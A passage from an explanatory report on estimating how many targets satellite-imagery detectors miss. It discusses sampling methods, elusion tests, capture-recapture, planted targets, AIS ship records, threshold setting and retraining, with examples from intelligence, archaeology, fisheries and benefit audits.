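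Its confidence intervals were also too narrow. On the roost data, the best version of the nominal 95 percent intervals contained the "true" count only about 80 percent of the time. Perez and colleagues point out that a few very large ratios can dominate the result, and a small sample that contains none of them makes the estimate look more certain than it is. An agency using weighted sampling should test its intervals on fully labelled imagery before relying on them.

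### Methods from 2025 and 2026

*Active Measurement* (Hamilton, Lai and colleagues, 2025) extended DISCount by retraining the detector as people label tiles and by never drawing the same tile twice. One test used a photograph of a flock of swallows over reeds, cut into 1,426 tiles. After people had labelled 50 tiles, the estimate was 11,977 birds, give or take 1,076, compared with a true count of 12,486. Hamilton and colleagues had annotated the birds in every tile, so the true count included those the detector missed.

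They also reused the screened roosts, and their results on that data have the same weakness as DISCount's. With 200 of roughly 765 days labelled per station, the average error was 6 percent. In most of their experiments, the intervals came close to the intended coverage as the sample grew.

Other recent methods estimate a model's error rate directly. In *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026) have a second model predict the label of every item, which gives a predicted error for each. People label a sample, and their labels correct the predictions. If the predictions track the real errors, the corrections vary little between items, and fewer labels are needed. Relying too heavily on poor predictions can make the estimate less precise than it would be without them. The method always draws a small share of items uniformly, so that every item has some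 chance of selection. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) similarly uses updated predictions to choose items and adjust the estimate.

Ashouritaklimi and colleagues tested their method on tables of data and on image classification, where the model labels a whole picture. Missed vehicles are a harder case. A second detector is likely to miss many of the same vehicles as the first, so its predictions will be least useful for the vehicles the agency needs help finding.

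A method that chooses all its tiles in one batch is easier to fit into analysts' working week. One such method, from Marsigli and Lopez de Haro's *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026), divides items into strata and then samples suspicious items more heavily within each. On a set of handwritten digits where the model was wrong 1 percent of the time, 100 labels chosen this way gave about a ninth of the squared error of 100 random ones. On a small breast cancer dataset, importance sampling alone did slightly worse than random sampling, while the combination did better. On another set of digits, adding strata made importance sampling less efficient. None of these tests involved errors as rare as one in 1,000 tiles.

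*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) found that the apparent benefit of adaptive sampling changed when the baseline was sampling from ten simple score bands instead of uniform sampling. It recommends comparing adaptive sampling with score bands on the same scores and counting any labels used in a pilot. An agency starting out should probably use a few score bands and reserve a large share of the sample for tiles with no candidate.

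### Pooling tiles

Anirudh and Turaga borrowed another shortcut from disease testing. When an infection is rare, a laboratory can mix several blood samples and test them together, since one negative result clears them all. Anirudh and Turaga blended pairs of unflagged image patches into single pictures, so that a person could check two at once for pedestrians. The check stops after a fixed number of positive pictures, and the share of patches with a pedestrian is:

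p = 1 − (1 − n ÷ T)^(1/s)

Here n is the number of positive pictures, T the number of pictures checked, and s the number of patches in each picture. If the second positive is the hundredth picture checked and each picture blends two patches, p is about 1 percent.

They stopped at two positives, which is quick but very imprecise. The 95 percent interval runs from about an eighth to nearly three times the estimate. They also simulated the answers from existing labels, so the experiment doesn't show whether people can spot a pedestrian in a blended picture. On a crowded street dataset, the method underestimated the number of misses.

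A laboratory saves money by pooling samples because a pooled test costs about the same as a single one. Blending two satellite tiles could save analysts time, but it halves the contrast of a vehicle that may already be faint, so they could miss more targets. An agency would have to test for this with its own analysts before using the method.

### Elusion tests in lawsuits

Lawyers already use elusion tests to check searches of large document collections. In American lawsuits, each side must hand over documents relevant to the other's requests, and software often decides which ones people read. ACEDS's *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation* defines an elusion test as a random sample of the documents that nobody plans to review or hand over. Courts have sometimes required one. According to e-Discovery Team's *Elusion Random Sample Test Ordered Under Rule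 26(g)*, the parties in a 2018 case brought by the City of Rockford had agreed to search by keyword, and the judge found that randomly sampling the remaining documents was a reasonable burden.

A sample can estimate how many documents a search missed, but it won't find most of them. According to the decision on FindLaw, a court-appointed official in Deal Genius v. O2COOL ordered an elusion test, which samples the documents a search did not return. Deal Genius found two relevant documents in a sample of 2,397. The law firm Sidley reports that a targeted search of the same unreturned documents then found 28 relevant ones, and another found 18 more that O2COOL also wanted. These results don't necessarily conflict, because if there were 50,000 unreturned documents, two in 2,397 would imply about 42 relevant ones. An agency that finds a missed vehicle in its sample should search for similar vehicles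 elsewhere, but it shouldn't add those finds to the random sample.

The main objection to elusion tests is that they check only the unread documents. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* gives an example with 5,000,000 documents. Reviewers judge 250,000 relevant and 750,000 irrelevant, and nobody reads the other 4,000,000. A sample of the unread documents implies that 80,000 relevant ones were missed, so recall seems to be 76 percent. But samples of the documents that were read show that 25,000 of those judged relevant are not, and that reviewers wrongly rejected 300,000 relevant ones. Recall is then 225,000 out of 605,000, or 37 percent.

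That article's author advises plaintiffs, who benefit from stricter checks, and its example is invented, but the real comparisons it cites support the same conclusion. O'Halloran, Grossman and colleagues (2024) found cases in which the elusion method overstated recall by 16 to 36 percentage points. In a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave, an elusion sample gave recall of 100 percent, while an expert's blind review of a sample from the whole collection gave 64 percent. The elusion sample turned up no relevant documents among those the software had discarded, but human reviewers had rejected many relevant documents that the software showed them.

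Courts have begun to accept the objection. According to eDiscovery Today's *Informal Discovery Dispute* (2025), the judge in the Insulin Pricing litigation declined in April 2025 to approve a company's elusion-based plan because she was concerned that its recall figures could be opaque and unreliable. She ordered a method that also samples the reviewed documents. But in another case, a *Joint Status Report* (2026) filed in July 2026 lists the validation method as still in dispute.

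For imagery, the remedy is to also recheck samples of accepted and rejected detections. In the example with 8,000 confirmed tiles, suppose the recheck shows that 800 of them were wrongly accepted and that 500 of the 2,000 rejected tiles held real targets. The detector flagged 7,700 real targets and missed about 990, so its recall is still 89 percent. But only 7,200 of the about 8,690 targets reached the report, so the combined recall of the detector and analysts is 83 percent. An agency that publishes a recall figure needs to say which of the two it means.

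People rechecking a flagged tile should also search the rest of it. If a tile can hold several vehicles, the detector may have marked one and missed another, and a sample of unflagged tiles would not include that miss.

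## Establishing what the sampled imagery really contains

The sampling calculations assume that people find every target in the tiles they search. In the example with 8,000 confirmed tiles, the three targets found in the sample implied recall of 89 percent. But BAE's analysts each found only about half of the known aircraft in their image. If the searchers also found only half of the targets, the sample contained about six, which implies about 1,980 misses and recall of 80 percent.

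Searchers' false alarms matter just as much when targets are rare. If searchers mistake a shed for a truck in one empty tile per thousand, they add about three false targets to the three real ones and double the estimated number of misses. A larger sample does not correct either error.

An agency therefore needs good ground truth for its sample. It can use blind readers, the overlap between two independent searches, planted targets, or outside records such as ships' radio signals. Because blind readers can search any tile, most audits will have to start with them and then use the other methods to find out how much the readers missed.

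### Blind double reading

Two people search each sampled tile separately, without seeing the detector's marks or each other's. An object counts as real if both mark it. If only one does, a third reader decides, without knowing who made the mark.

The third reader should judge these disputed objects mixed with undisputed ones and patches that nobody marked, because people tend to confirm what someone else has proposed. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) compared the labels people gave to objects with and without a suggested answer. The suggestion swayed people on some everyday photographs but had little or no effect on one set of street scenes.

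Archaeologists made a similar comparison in the southern Peruvian highlands. Trained teams had searched satellite images by eye for GeoPACHA, an online platform for recording ancient sites in the Andes. Other researchers on the project trained a neural network to find ruined buildings and ran it over about 3,000 square kilometres that the teams had also covered. Neither search used the other's results. The researchers then reviewed the places that only the network had marked.

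| | Sites |
|---|---|
| Found by both | 453 |
| Found only by the experts | 289 |
| Found only by the network and confirmed on review | 315 |
| All known sites | 1,057 |

The experts found 70 percent of the known sites and the network found 73 percent. The experts made almost no false marks, but 716 of the network's marks were false alarms, so its precision was about 52 percent. An auditor who treated the experts' list as complete would also have counted the 315 sites that only the network found as false alarms, and put the network's precision at 31 percent.

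The reviewers of those 315 sites knew that the network had marked each one, so they may have been too ready to accept them as real. The 70 and 73 percent figures are also pooled recall, which leaves out any site that both searches missed. The archaeologists expected very few such sites, but the overlap between the two searches suggests about 200, as the next method shows.

Some teams use three readers and a majority vote instead, which is a poor way to look for misses. Blushtein-Livnon, Svoray and Dorman (2024), in *Performance of Human Annotators in Object Detection and Segmentation*, had 24 students mark small solar panels in aerial photographs of the Negev desert. In every arrangement, the students overlooked real panels more often than they marked false ones. Teams of three had better precision than individuals, and voting teams did better on this measure than teams whose members corrected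 each other's work in turn. Neither kind of team found a significantly larger share of the real panels than individuals did. The six students with professional experience did no better than the others. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a modest improvement.

A majority vote throws away every object that only one reader noticed. If three readers each find 70 percent of the targets independently, at least two of them agree on 78 percent, but between them they see 97 percent. Two readers together see 91 percent, according to the formula that *Drone images afford more detections of marine wildlife than real-time observers* uses for pairs of people counting dugongs from an aircraft:

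share seen by at least one = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of the objects that each reader sees. Real pairs of readers will see less than 91 percent of the objects, because both tend to overlook the same difficult ones. An audit should keep every mark and let the third reader remove the false ones.

Even very careful labelling misses some objects. Penquitt and colleagues relabelled four standard sets of photographs, with several rounds in which people looked for objects that earlier labellers had missed. The number of labelled objects rose by 40 percent in COCO, a set of everyday photographs, and by 60 percent in KITTI, a set of street scenes. The KITTI figure includes objects in areas that the original labellers had deliberately ignored. Experts who checked a random sample of the images found that the new labels still missed 4 to 12 percent of the visible objects.

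Many of the objects missing from the original COCO labels were small. Of the 16,219 missing objects, only 2,685 were at least 40 pixels high and clear enough for the labellers to agree on strongly. A six-metre truck is about 12 pixels long in an image with half-metre pixels, so labels for satellite imagery could easily have larger gaps. Penquitt and colleagues also found that the better labels changed detectors' scores but mostly not their ranking. Incomplete ground truth may therefore be good enough to choose between two detectors, but not to measure either one's recall.

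### Capture-recapture

Capture-recapture is the overlap method applied earlier to detectors A and B, and a person can take the place of detector B. Suppose the detector finds 800 real objects, a person who searches without seeing the marks finds 600, and 500 are on both lists. The detector found five sixths of the person's objects, so its 800 finds should be about five sixths of the total:

total = detector's finds × person's finds ÷ finds in common

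total = 800 × 600 ÷ 500 = 960

The detector's recall is again 83 percent, and the person's is 63 percent. The two lists contain 900 different objects, so about 60 more are on neither. The calculation needs a record of which objects each searcher found, not just two totals. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017), which studies the same problem in quality control, lists the three counts needed: defects found only by the first inspector, only by the second, and by both.

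If there are another 200 vehicles under camouflage that both the detector and the person miss, the true total is 1,160 and the detector's recall is 69 percent. The formula still gives 83 percent because none of the three counts has changed. Objects that both searchers are bound to miss lower the detector's true recall without affecting the estimate, so they can only make the detector look better than it is.

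The same thing happens, to a lesser degree, when some objects are merely harder for both to find. Suppose there are 600 vehicles in the open and 400 under trees, and the detector and the person each find 90 percent of the first group and 30 percent of the second. Each finds 660 vehicles, and on average they have 522 in common. The formula gives a total of about 834 vehicles and recall of 79 percent, but the true figures are 1,000 and 66 percent. Applying the formula separately to open ground and trees would give the right answer, but the agency can separate the groups only if it can recognise what makes a vehicle hard to find.

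Wildlife researchers have long known that this kind of variation makes totals too low, but it caused surprisingly little error in *Effects of distance on detectability of Arctic waterfowl using double‐observer sampling*, a helicopter survey. The helicopter's floats hid the nearest birds from the rear observer, who seemed to compensate by concentrating on birds farther away. The researchers suspect that these differences between the observers helped keep the error small. This is a reason for an imagery audit to give the second searcher an image from a different sensor or angle, provided it was taken at nearly the same time as the first.

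For the Andes survey, the formula gives 742 × 768 ÷ 453, or about 1,258 sites. That is 201 more than the two searches found between them, and it lowers the network's recall from 73 to 61 percent. Ruins that are faint in every satellite image would lower recall further. But the estimate of 1,258 could be too high if the reviewers wrongly confirmed any of the 315 sites, or if the researchers failed to match two marks on the same site.

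The two searches have to be independent. In the elephant survey described in *Testing the Accuracy of Aerial Surveys for Large Mammals*, the researchers hung an opaque cloth behind each front observer so that the rear observers could not take cues from them. An imagery reader who can see the detector's boxes can take cues from the detector. If the boxes lead the person in the first example to 100 more of the detector's objects, the person's list grows to 700 and the overlap to 600. The detector's estimated recall rises to 86 percent even though it has found nothing new.

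Comparing a detector with a person requires both flagged and unflagged tiles, because the detector has no finds in unflagged ones. Within the unflagged sample, the agency can compare its two readers instead. If one finds 12 targets, the other finds 10, and 8 are the same, they have found 14 between them, and the formula gives an estimated total of 15. The estimate is rough because the counts are so small, and it still leaves out vehicles that neither reader can recognise.

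### Planted targets

An agency can avoid this problem by planting a known number of targets. It can park vehicles at recorded positions before a satellite passes over, or paste pictures of vehicles into existing images. If it parks 40 trucks and the detector flags 30, recall for those trucks is 75 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 59 to 87 percent. The number of trucks needed doesn't depend on how rare real targets are, whereas a random sample may need hundreds of thousands of tiles when they are rare.

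The decommissioned tank that a program picked out in the 2020 exercise was a target of this sort, but one tank isn't enough to estimate a miss rate. Airports run such tests routinely. Software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag, and the screener must treat it as real. The software then reveals that the threat was fictional and records whether the screener caught it. This lets the airport continually measure how well its screeners detect threats without sending weapons through its checkpoints.

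The airport test measures how well screeners notice the pictures in the library, not how often they miss a type of bomb that nobody thought to include. Screeners may also learn to recognise pictures they have seen before. The shadows, sharpness or edges of pasted vehicles may not match the surrounding image, which could make the vehicles unusually easy or hard for a detector to find.

Real vehicles avoid those faults but are still imperfect stand-ins for an enemy's. An army will usually use its own trucks, on ground it controls, and a crew on exercise has less reason to hide well than one that expects an attack. Forty trucks in one field on one sunny morning share the same light and background, so the interval above would be too narrow. A better exercise would spread the trucks over many sites and days and have a separate team hide some of them from the people who built the detector.

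Planted targets may be most useful for checking the audit's readers. If the agency mixes 60 of them into the sampled tiles and the readers find 45, the readers miss about a quarter, and the agency can divide its count of the detector's misses by 0.75. The three missed targets in the first example would become four, and recall would fall from 89 to 86 percent. This correction is too small if the planted vehicles are easier to see than the ones the detector misses. Vehicles that the detector missed and another source later confirmed make better test targets. The readers should see few enough test targets that targets still seem rare, because people search more carefully when they expect to find something.

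### Ships that broadcast their position

Many ships broadcast their identity and position by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), and satellites record these signals. Ship detectors often search images from radar satellites, which work at night and through cloud. If a ship was broadcasting from inside the area of a radar image and the detector didn't flag it, the AIS record documents the miss without anyone having to search the image.

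*Revealing the global longline fleet with satellite radar* (Kroodsma, Hochberg and colleagues, 2022) matched ships' broadcast signals to detections in 24 radar images of fishing grounds in the Indian and Pacific Oceans. Based on the signals, broadcasting ships probably appeared in the images 529 times. The detector found 391 of these appearances, or 74 percent. It found more than 90 percent of ships 60 metres long but about 20 percent of ships 20 metres long.

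Radar also detected 102 vessels that matched no broadcast signal, 88 of them in the Indian Ocean. Kroodsma and colleagues used radar's detection rate for ships of each length to estimate how many silent ships would produce those 88 detections. Their estimate was 172, give or take 30, which means radar had missed roughly 84 silent ships. The method assumes that radar detects a silent ship as well as a broadcasting ship of the same length. They acknowledge that this may be wrong, for example if silent ships are made of different materials.

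Global Fishing Watch, the organisation behind much of this work, later applied the same idea to the world's coastal waters. *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea* (Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues, 2024) counted only ships that had broadcast their positions within two minutes of the radar image, so there was little doubt about where each ship was. The detector found over 95 percent of ships longer than 50 metres and about 80 percent of those between 25 and 50 metres, but the rate dropped steeply below 25 metres. The detector also did worse when ships were less than a kilometre apart.

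These are among the best public recall figures for any detector that searches satellite images, but they cover only ships that were broadcasting their positions. The same study estimates that about three quarters of industrial fishing vessels do not appear in public tracking data. It also used broadcasting ships to tune the detector, so the detector may find them more reliably than silent ones. An army could run the same test on land with its own GPS-tracked vehicles, but it too would be unsure whether the result holds for enemy vehicles.

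Adding human readers fills some of the gap. *xView3-SAR* (Paolo, Lin and colleagues, 2022) describes a public dataset that Global Fishing Watch and the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit built for ship detectors. Professional labellers searched 437 radar images by eye, and the team combined their marks with the output of Global Fishing Watch's existing software. The published shares imply that the software had found only about 54 percent of the objects the labellers marked. That figure isn't comparable with the 80 and 95 percent above, because the labellers also marked fixed structures such as platforms, and marked some objects with low confidence. But it suggests how much an audit could miss by checking only against ships that broadcast.

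In the competition that used the dataset, an object counted as real if a labeller had marked it with at least medium confidence or if it had a high-confidence match to a signal. A boat that sent no signal and that no labeller noticed was therefore missing from the ground truth, and a detector that found it would have lost points for a false alarm.

### Registries and site visits

Official registries can also supply known targets. Kasmi, Saint-Drenan and colleagues (2026), in *Nationally Consistent, Locally Incomplete*, used a detector to count rooftop solar panels in aerial photographs of France. They measured its recall by checking whether its detections included installations identified independently. Recall was 84 percent on the benchmark but 61 percent after all later processing steps. Because filters after the detector can also lose targets, an auditor should compare the ground truth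 with what reached the analyst's screen.

After correcting for both kinds of error, Kasmi and colleagues estimated a national capacity within 3.3 percent of the grid operator's registry. But in southern Corsica, the registry covered only 39 percent of the estimated capacity. Agreement on a national total is therefore weak evidence that a registry is complete in any one place. An agency that treated this one as complete would count many real panels in southern Corsica as false alarms.

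Visiting a site is a very good way to settle whether a particular detection is real, but it can't measure misses if people visit only the places the detector flagged. A trial in Wisconsin shows how much effort measuring precision alone can take. Rothbacher, Rodolfa and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Environmental Protection*, tested a detector that searched satellite images for manure spread on snowy fields, which can pollute rivers. In early 2023, volunteers from an environmental group drove about 4,300 miles and spent 175 hours checking flagged fields. They could see 284 of the fields from the road and found manure on 93 of those, so precision was about 33 percent.

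In its own trial, the state's environmental agency confirmed manure at 64 of 533 flagged places. Rothbacher and colleagues calculate that flagged images were 77 times as likely to show manure as images chosen at random (12 percent versus 0.16 percent). The 0.16 percent matches 64 divided by all 40,995 images in the project, so they seem to have counted every unflagged image as free of manure. If another 64 unflagged images showed manure, the ratio would be half as large.

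Volunteers in the trial found some misses by accident. While driving to flagged fields or in their daily lives, they noticed 34 other places with manure. Five reports were too vague to locate, and 14 places lay outside the area the detector searched. The detector had given two a score too low for follow-up and had not identified the remaining 13. Rothbacher and colleagues say that these sightings are neither complete nor representative, and that the trial did not sample the full range of scores.

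The same volunteers could have produced a miss rate if the organisers had chosen some roads at random and asked the drivers to record every field with manure along them. The share of those fields that the detector had flagged would have estimated its recall near roads. Visiting individual unflagged fields at random would work in principle, but where manure is rare, most trips would find nothing. An intelligence agency can seldom send anyone to look, so its site visits are probably best kept for disputed objects in the random sample.

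### Targets that nobody could see

When Rothbacher and colleagues looked for the 13 unidentified places in the satellite images, they could see manure in only one. The image was poor or missing for many of the others. Whether the other 12 count as misses depends on what the audit is meant to measure.

People who count whales from aircraft can miss an animal for two reasons, which *Co-Occurrence and Habitat Use of Fin Whales, Striped Dolphins* calls availability bias (the animal is underwater and nobody could have seen it) and perception bias (it is at the surface but the observer overlooks it). In imagery, a truck in a garage or under cloud is like the submerged whale, and a truck in plain view that the detector doesn't flag is like the overlooked one.

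An audit of the detector should count every target that a competent person could identify in the image, including those its own readers happened to overlook. An audit of whether the whole system can declare an area clear should count every target that was there. The two results are linked:

system recall = share of targets visible in the imagery × detector recall

In the capture-recapture example, suppose that nobody could identify the 200 camouflaged vehicles in the image, even if told where to look. Then 960 of the 1,160 vehicles (83 percent) were visible. The detector's own recall is the share of those it found, also 83 percent, and the system's recall is 69 percent. If a trained analyst could recognise the camouflaged vehicles, the detector's recall is 69 percent as well. A commander deciding whether to send troops down a road needs the 69 percent figure in either case.

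The choice also makes a large difference in the real studies. The Andes experts recorded 844 sites, but 102 were not visible in the images the network searched. The network found 61 percent of the experts' visible sites and 54 percent of all 844. In the Wisconsin sightings, the detector itself missed about three places, if manure was visible in the two places with low scores. The monitoring programme missed 15 places within its search area, or 29 if its job was to find manure anywhere.

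Counting objects that the sensor can't show makes a detector look much worse than it is. Fishing crews in the ship study also attached AIS beacons to their lines, and about 900 of them were probably inside the 24 radar images. The beacons' reflectors are about a metre across, and each pixel covered about 40 metres. If Kroodsma and colleagues had counted the beacons as ships, the detector's recall would have come out below 30 percent instead of 74 percent.

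An agency that wants a good result will be more tempted to exclude targets, since it can blame almost any miss on haze or shadow afterwards. It should write its rule for visibility before anyone sees the results, and the people who apply the rule should not know which targets the detector flagged. The agency also shouldn't show them only the spot where a vehicle is known to have been, because people easily see what they expect in a few grey pixels. It is fairer to show them that spot among similar empty ones and have them pick the one that contains a vehicle. If they do no better than chance, the vehicle was not visible, and the agency should report it as a limit of the imagery, not as a miss by the detector.

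## Acting on a measured miss rate

Once an agency has estimated its detector's recall, it can set the confidence threshold by weighing missed objects against false alarms. It can also judge how much to trust an empty result, decide where analysts should spend their time, and retrain the detector on objects it missed.

### Setting the confidence threshold

Suppose the agency has estimated by sampling that an area contains 1,200 real objects. It runs its detector over the same imagery at two thresholds.

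| | High threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged detections | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| Real objects among them | 800 | 1,080 |
| False alarms | 200 | 1,420 |
| Misses | 400 | 120 |
| Precision | 80% | 43% |
| Recall | 67% | 90% |
| Review time at 10 seconds a decision | 2.8 hours | 6.9 hours |

The low threshold cuts the number of misses from 400 to 120. But a manager who has only the log of analysts' decisions would probably prefer the high threshold, because the share of detections that analysts reject rises from 20 to 57 percent when the threshold drops. The log also shows 280 more accepted detections, but if the threshold changed from one month to the next, these could be objects that had newly arrived.

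The usual summary score, F1, is also higher at the high threshold. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and in this example it falls from 0.73 to 0.58 when the threshold is lowered. Kim and Moghimi (2026), in *Multimodal Urban Tree Detection from Satellite and Street-Level Imagery*, report that their satellite detector had its best F1 at a threshold of 0.41, with precision of 81 percent and recall of 75 percent. F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, which is reasonable for an inventory of trees but not for a search in which a missed launcher could lead to deaths and a false alarm takes ten seconds to reject.

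It is more useful to calculate how much review time each additional detection takes. The low threshold adds 1,500 decisions, which take 4 hours and 10 minutes and yield 280 more real objects. That is about 54 seconds of review per object, including the time to reject between four and five false alarms, and the agency can decide whether the extra detections justify that time.

Ten seconds per detection is an assumption. In *We don't need no bounding-boxes* (Papadopoulos, Uijlings and colleagues, 2016), people took an average of 1.6 seconds to say whether a box was correct, but the images were everyday photographs. Nearly half of their mistakes involved objects that filled less than a tenth of the picture, and a vehicle in a satellite image fills far less than that. If analysts need a minute to compare each detection with an older image, the additional review takes 25 hours.

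The volume of detections limits how far an agency can lower its detection threshold. Whitworth (2025), in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, said that the NGA sifts through millions of detections a day. Reviewing a million detections at ten seconds each would take about 350 analysts a full eight-hour shift. An agency could therefore set a low threshold for rare and dangerous objects, such as missile launchers, and a higher one for ordinary trucks. Whitworth also called the speed at which the models run the best measure of the agency's year. A detector runs about equally fast at either threshold, so its speed doesn't help an agency choose between them.

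Analysts may also judge less accurately when most of what they see is false alarms. If they accept 95 percent of the real objects flagged at the high threshold, 760 reach the report. At the low threshold, fewer than 760 would reach it only if analysts accepted less than about 70 percent. The volunteers in the face-matching experiment accepted only 67 percent of true matches, so the agency should test its analysts at the new threshold. It should also count the false alarms they accept. If they accept 5 percent of false alarms at either threshold, lowering the threshold raises the number in the report from 10 to 71.

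### What "nothing detected" is worth

Suppose 300 of 1,000 similar sites hold a missile launcher, so each site has a 30 percent chance of holding one before anyone looks. The detector raises a false alarm at 5 percent of the 700 empty sites, leaving 665 unflagged. If its recall is 60 percent, it also misses 120 of the 300 launchers. A launcher is therefore present at 120 of the 785 unflagged sites, or about 15 percent. At 90 percent recall, the figure is 30 of 695, or about 4 percent.

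In general:

chance that a target is present = P × (1 − R) ÷ [P × (1 − R) + (1 − P) × (1 − A)]

P is the chance before the search that a site has a launcher, R is recall, and A is the share of empty sites at which the detector raises a false alarm. If nobody has measured recall, it could be anywhere from 0 to 100 percent, so the chance of a launcher at an unflagged site could be anywhere from about 31 percent down to zero.

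The recall figure must also match the conditions at the site. If the 30 percent reported for Maven in snow or cloud is recall, an empty result in those conditions would still leave a 24 percent chance that a launcher is present. For a commander, R should be the recall of the whole system.

A second empty result may be weaker evidence of absence than it seems. At 60 percent recall, it would lower the chance that the launcher is there from 15 to 7 percent if the detector's misses were unrelated. But if the launcher sits under the same netting on both days, the second image adds almost nothing, and an image from a different type of sensor would be more informative. Similarly, a detector with 60 percent recall would miss all ten vehicles in a group about once in 10,000 searches if its misses were unrelated, but one set of nets could hide all ten.

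Warning of an attack often depends on changes in counts. Whitworth told The Cipher Brief that in its warning mission, the NGA looks for anomalies relative to the past baseline. A baseline built from accepted detections changes whenever the detector's recall changes. Suppose a garrison has 100 vehicles and the detector finds 60 of them. Over the winter the garrison grows to 200 vehicles while snow halves recall to 30 percent, so the detector again finds 60 and the count shows no change.

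The opposite error is a false warning. A new model version with 90 percent recall would find 90 of the original 100 vehicles, which would look like a 50 percent build-up. Lowering the threshold in the earlier example would raise the count by 35 percent even if no vehicles had moved.

Analysts can correct for this by dividing each count by the recall measured under the same conditions. The corrected counts are 100 before the winter and 200 after it. However, uncertainty in recall makes the corrected counts uncertain too. In the sampling example with 8,000 confirmed tiles, recall was between 73 and 98 percent, so the true number of tiles with targets was between roughly 8,200 and 10,900. That range is too wide to detect a ten percent rise. When the agency changes models, it should run the old and new versions on the same images for a while, so that analysts can see how much of a jump in the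 counts comes from the software.

### Dividing analysts' time

Analysts can spend their next hour on more flagged detections or on imagery with no flags. A simulation of benefit payments offers a useful analogy. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, November 2026) examined how US states could correct mistakes in food aid before paying it out. States don't have the staff to recheck every case in full, and from October 2027 those with a payment error rate of 6 percent or more will have to pay part of the benefits themselves.

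The simulation compared three strategies. In the first, staff checked only discrepancies flagged by AI, such as wages that don't match a payslip. In the second, they used risk scores, which rank cases by how likely they are to contain an error but don't point to the error. In the third, they checked all the flags and then searched unflagged cases in order of risk. Of the 27 jurisdictions that started at or above 6 percent, flags alone brought 19 below it, risk scores alone 25, and the combination 26. In the typical jurisdiction where the last two strategies both worked, risk scores alone cost about seven times as much as the combination.

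The AI could detect only errors that left a trace in the case file, so it could not detect income from a job that the applicant never mentioned. As a result, staff in Massachusetts reviewed every flag and the error rate was still above the limit. An imagery agency would likewise review every flag and still miss some vehicles.

The combination failed in Washington, D.C., partly because staff who had checked a flag did not search the rest of that case. A variant that let them search it brought all 27 jurisdictions below the limit, but usually cost more. Similarly, an analyst who accepts one truck in a tile may not report another beside it.

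Chohlas-Wood assumed how well the AI would perform and did not test a tool on real case files. The assumptions were that the AI would flag 80 percent of the errors it could detect, that 80 percent of flags would be right, and that checking a flag would take half as long as an ordinary check. Flags alone worked in 14 to 27 jurisdictions, depending heavily on whether the AI could detect a narrower or broader range of errors, while the combination worked in 25 to 27.

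The simulation was possible only because state auditors already draw a random sample of cases every month and investigate each one closely, even interviewing recipients again. An imagery agency has to create its own closely examined random sample before it can compare strategies.

The analogy's main weakness is that payment errors are far more common than missed vehicles. The table uses the threshold example and the pace of the workers who counted buildings, about 26 seconds a tile. The shares of tiles with a missed vehicle are assumptions.

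| Where analysts look | Real objects found per hour |
|---|---|
| Detections above the high threshold | 288 |
| Additional detections at the low threshold | 67 |
| Unflagged tiles near known bases, if 1 in 50 has a miss | About 3 |
| Random unflagged tiles, if 1 in 1,000 has a miss | About 0.14 |

An agency that wants to find as many vehicles as possible should usually review lower-scoring candidates before it searches unflagged areas. It should then search the unflagged areas where misses are likely and important. Reviewing random tiles finds only about one vehicle every seven hours, but it is worth the time because it measures the miss rate. The agency should set aside a fixed number of hours for this review, because a manager who compares yields would otherwise cut it first.

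### Retraining on what the detector missed

A detector learns from images in which people have labelled the objects. During training, candidate regions that closely overlap a label become examples of the object, and the others become examples of background. Yang, Liang and Carin (2020), in *Object Detection as a Positive-Unlabeled Problem*, point out that this standard method implicitly assumes that every unlabelled region is background. If analysts only accept or reject detections, a truck that the detector missed has no label, so training penalises the next version for giving that truck a high score.

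Correcting the labels fully takes two kinds of work, according to *Iterative Bounding Box Annotation for Object Detection* (2020):

additions = real objects × (1 − recall)

removals = detections × (1 − precision)

At the high threshold in the first example, an analyst would have to add 400 missing objects and remove 200 false ones. An analyst who only accepts or rejects detections will remove the false ones without adding any of the missing objects.

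Experiments suggest that detectors tolerate randomly missing labels surprisingly well. Wu, Bodla and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Sampling for Robust Object Detection*, deleted labels from everyday photographs and retrained a standard detector. They scored it by mean average precision (mAP), which combines precision and recall across thresholds and averages the result over types of object. The detector scored 81 with all the labels, 77 with 30 percent missing and 69 with half missing. When training ignored the unlabelled objects instead of treating them as background, the scores with missing labels were 79 and 75. About half of the loss therefore came from having fewer examples, and the rest from learning to treat real objects as background.

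The detector still ranked objects fairly well, but it gave real objects lower scores. An agency that kept its old threshold after such retraining could miss many more objects than the change in mAP suggests. Wu and colleagues advise resetting the threshold for each type of object.

Two experiments on aerial images also removed labels at random. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Tiny Object Detection in Aerial Images amidst Label Noise*, studied objects less than 16 pixels across, about the size of a truck in a half-metre satellite image. Removing 60 percent of the labels lowered mAP by less than 2 points. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *S²Teacher*, kept only about a tenth of the labels in each image, and mAP fell from 70.8 to 63.3. Their method, which finds unlabelled objects during training and adds them, brought it back up to 69.1. Giving less weight to background suspected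 of containing unlabelled objects recovered only half a point.

These results are too reassuring because a detector's misses are not random. If someone deletes 30 percent of labels at random, about 70 percent of the trucks under netting keep theirs. But if the detector misses every truck under netting, none of them has a label, and training treats them all as background.

Kim and Moghimi tested something closer to this with street-level photographs of trees in Los Angeles. They retrained a detector over ten rounds on its own detections, keeping those that scored above 0.8. Recall fell from 75 to 67 percent, and missed trees rose from 955 to 1,253 out of 3,791. Precision stayed between 83 and 87 percent, and false alarms fell by a fifth. In a log of rejections, the detector would have appeared to be improving. No person reviewed these detections, and the high cut-off excluded many correct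 ones, so recall might fall more slowly under accept-or-reject review, but rejecting false alarms would not have added any of the missing trees.

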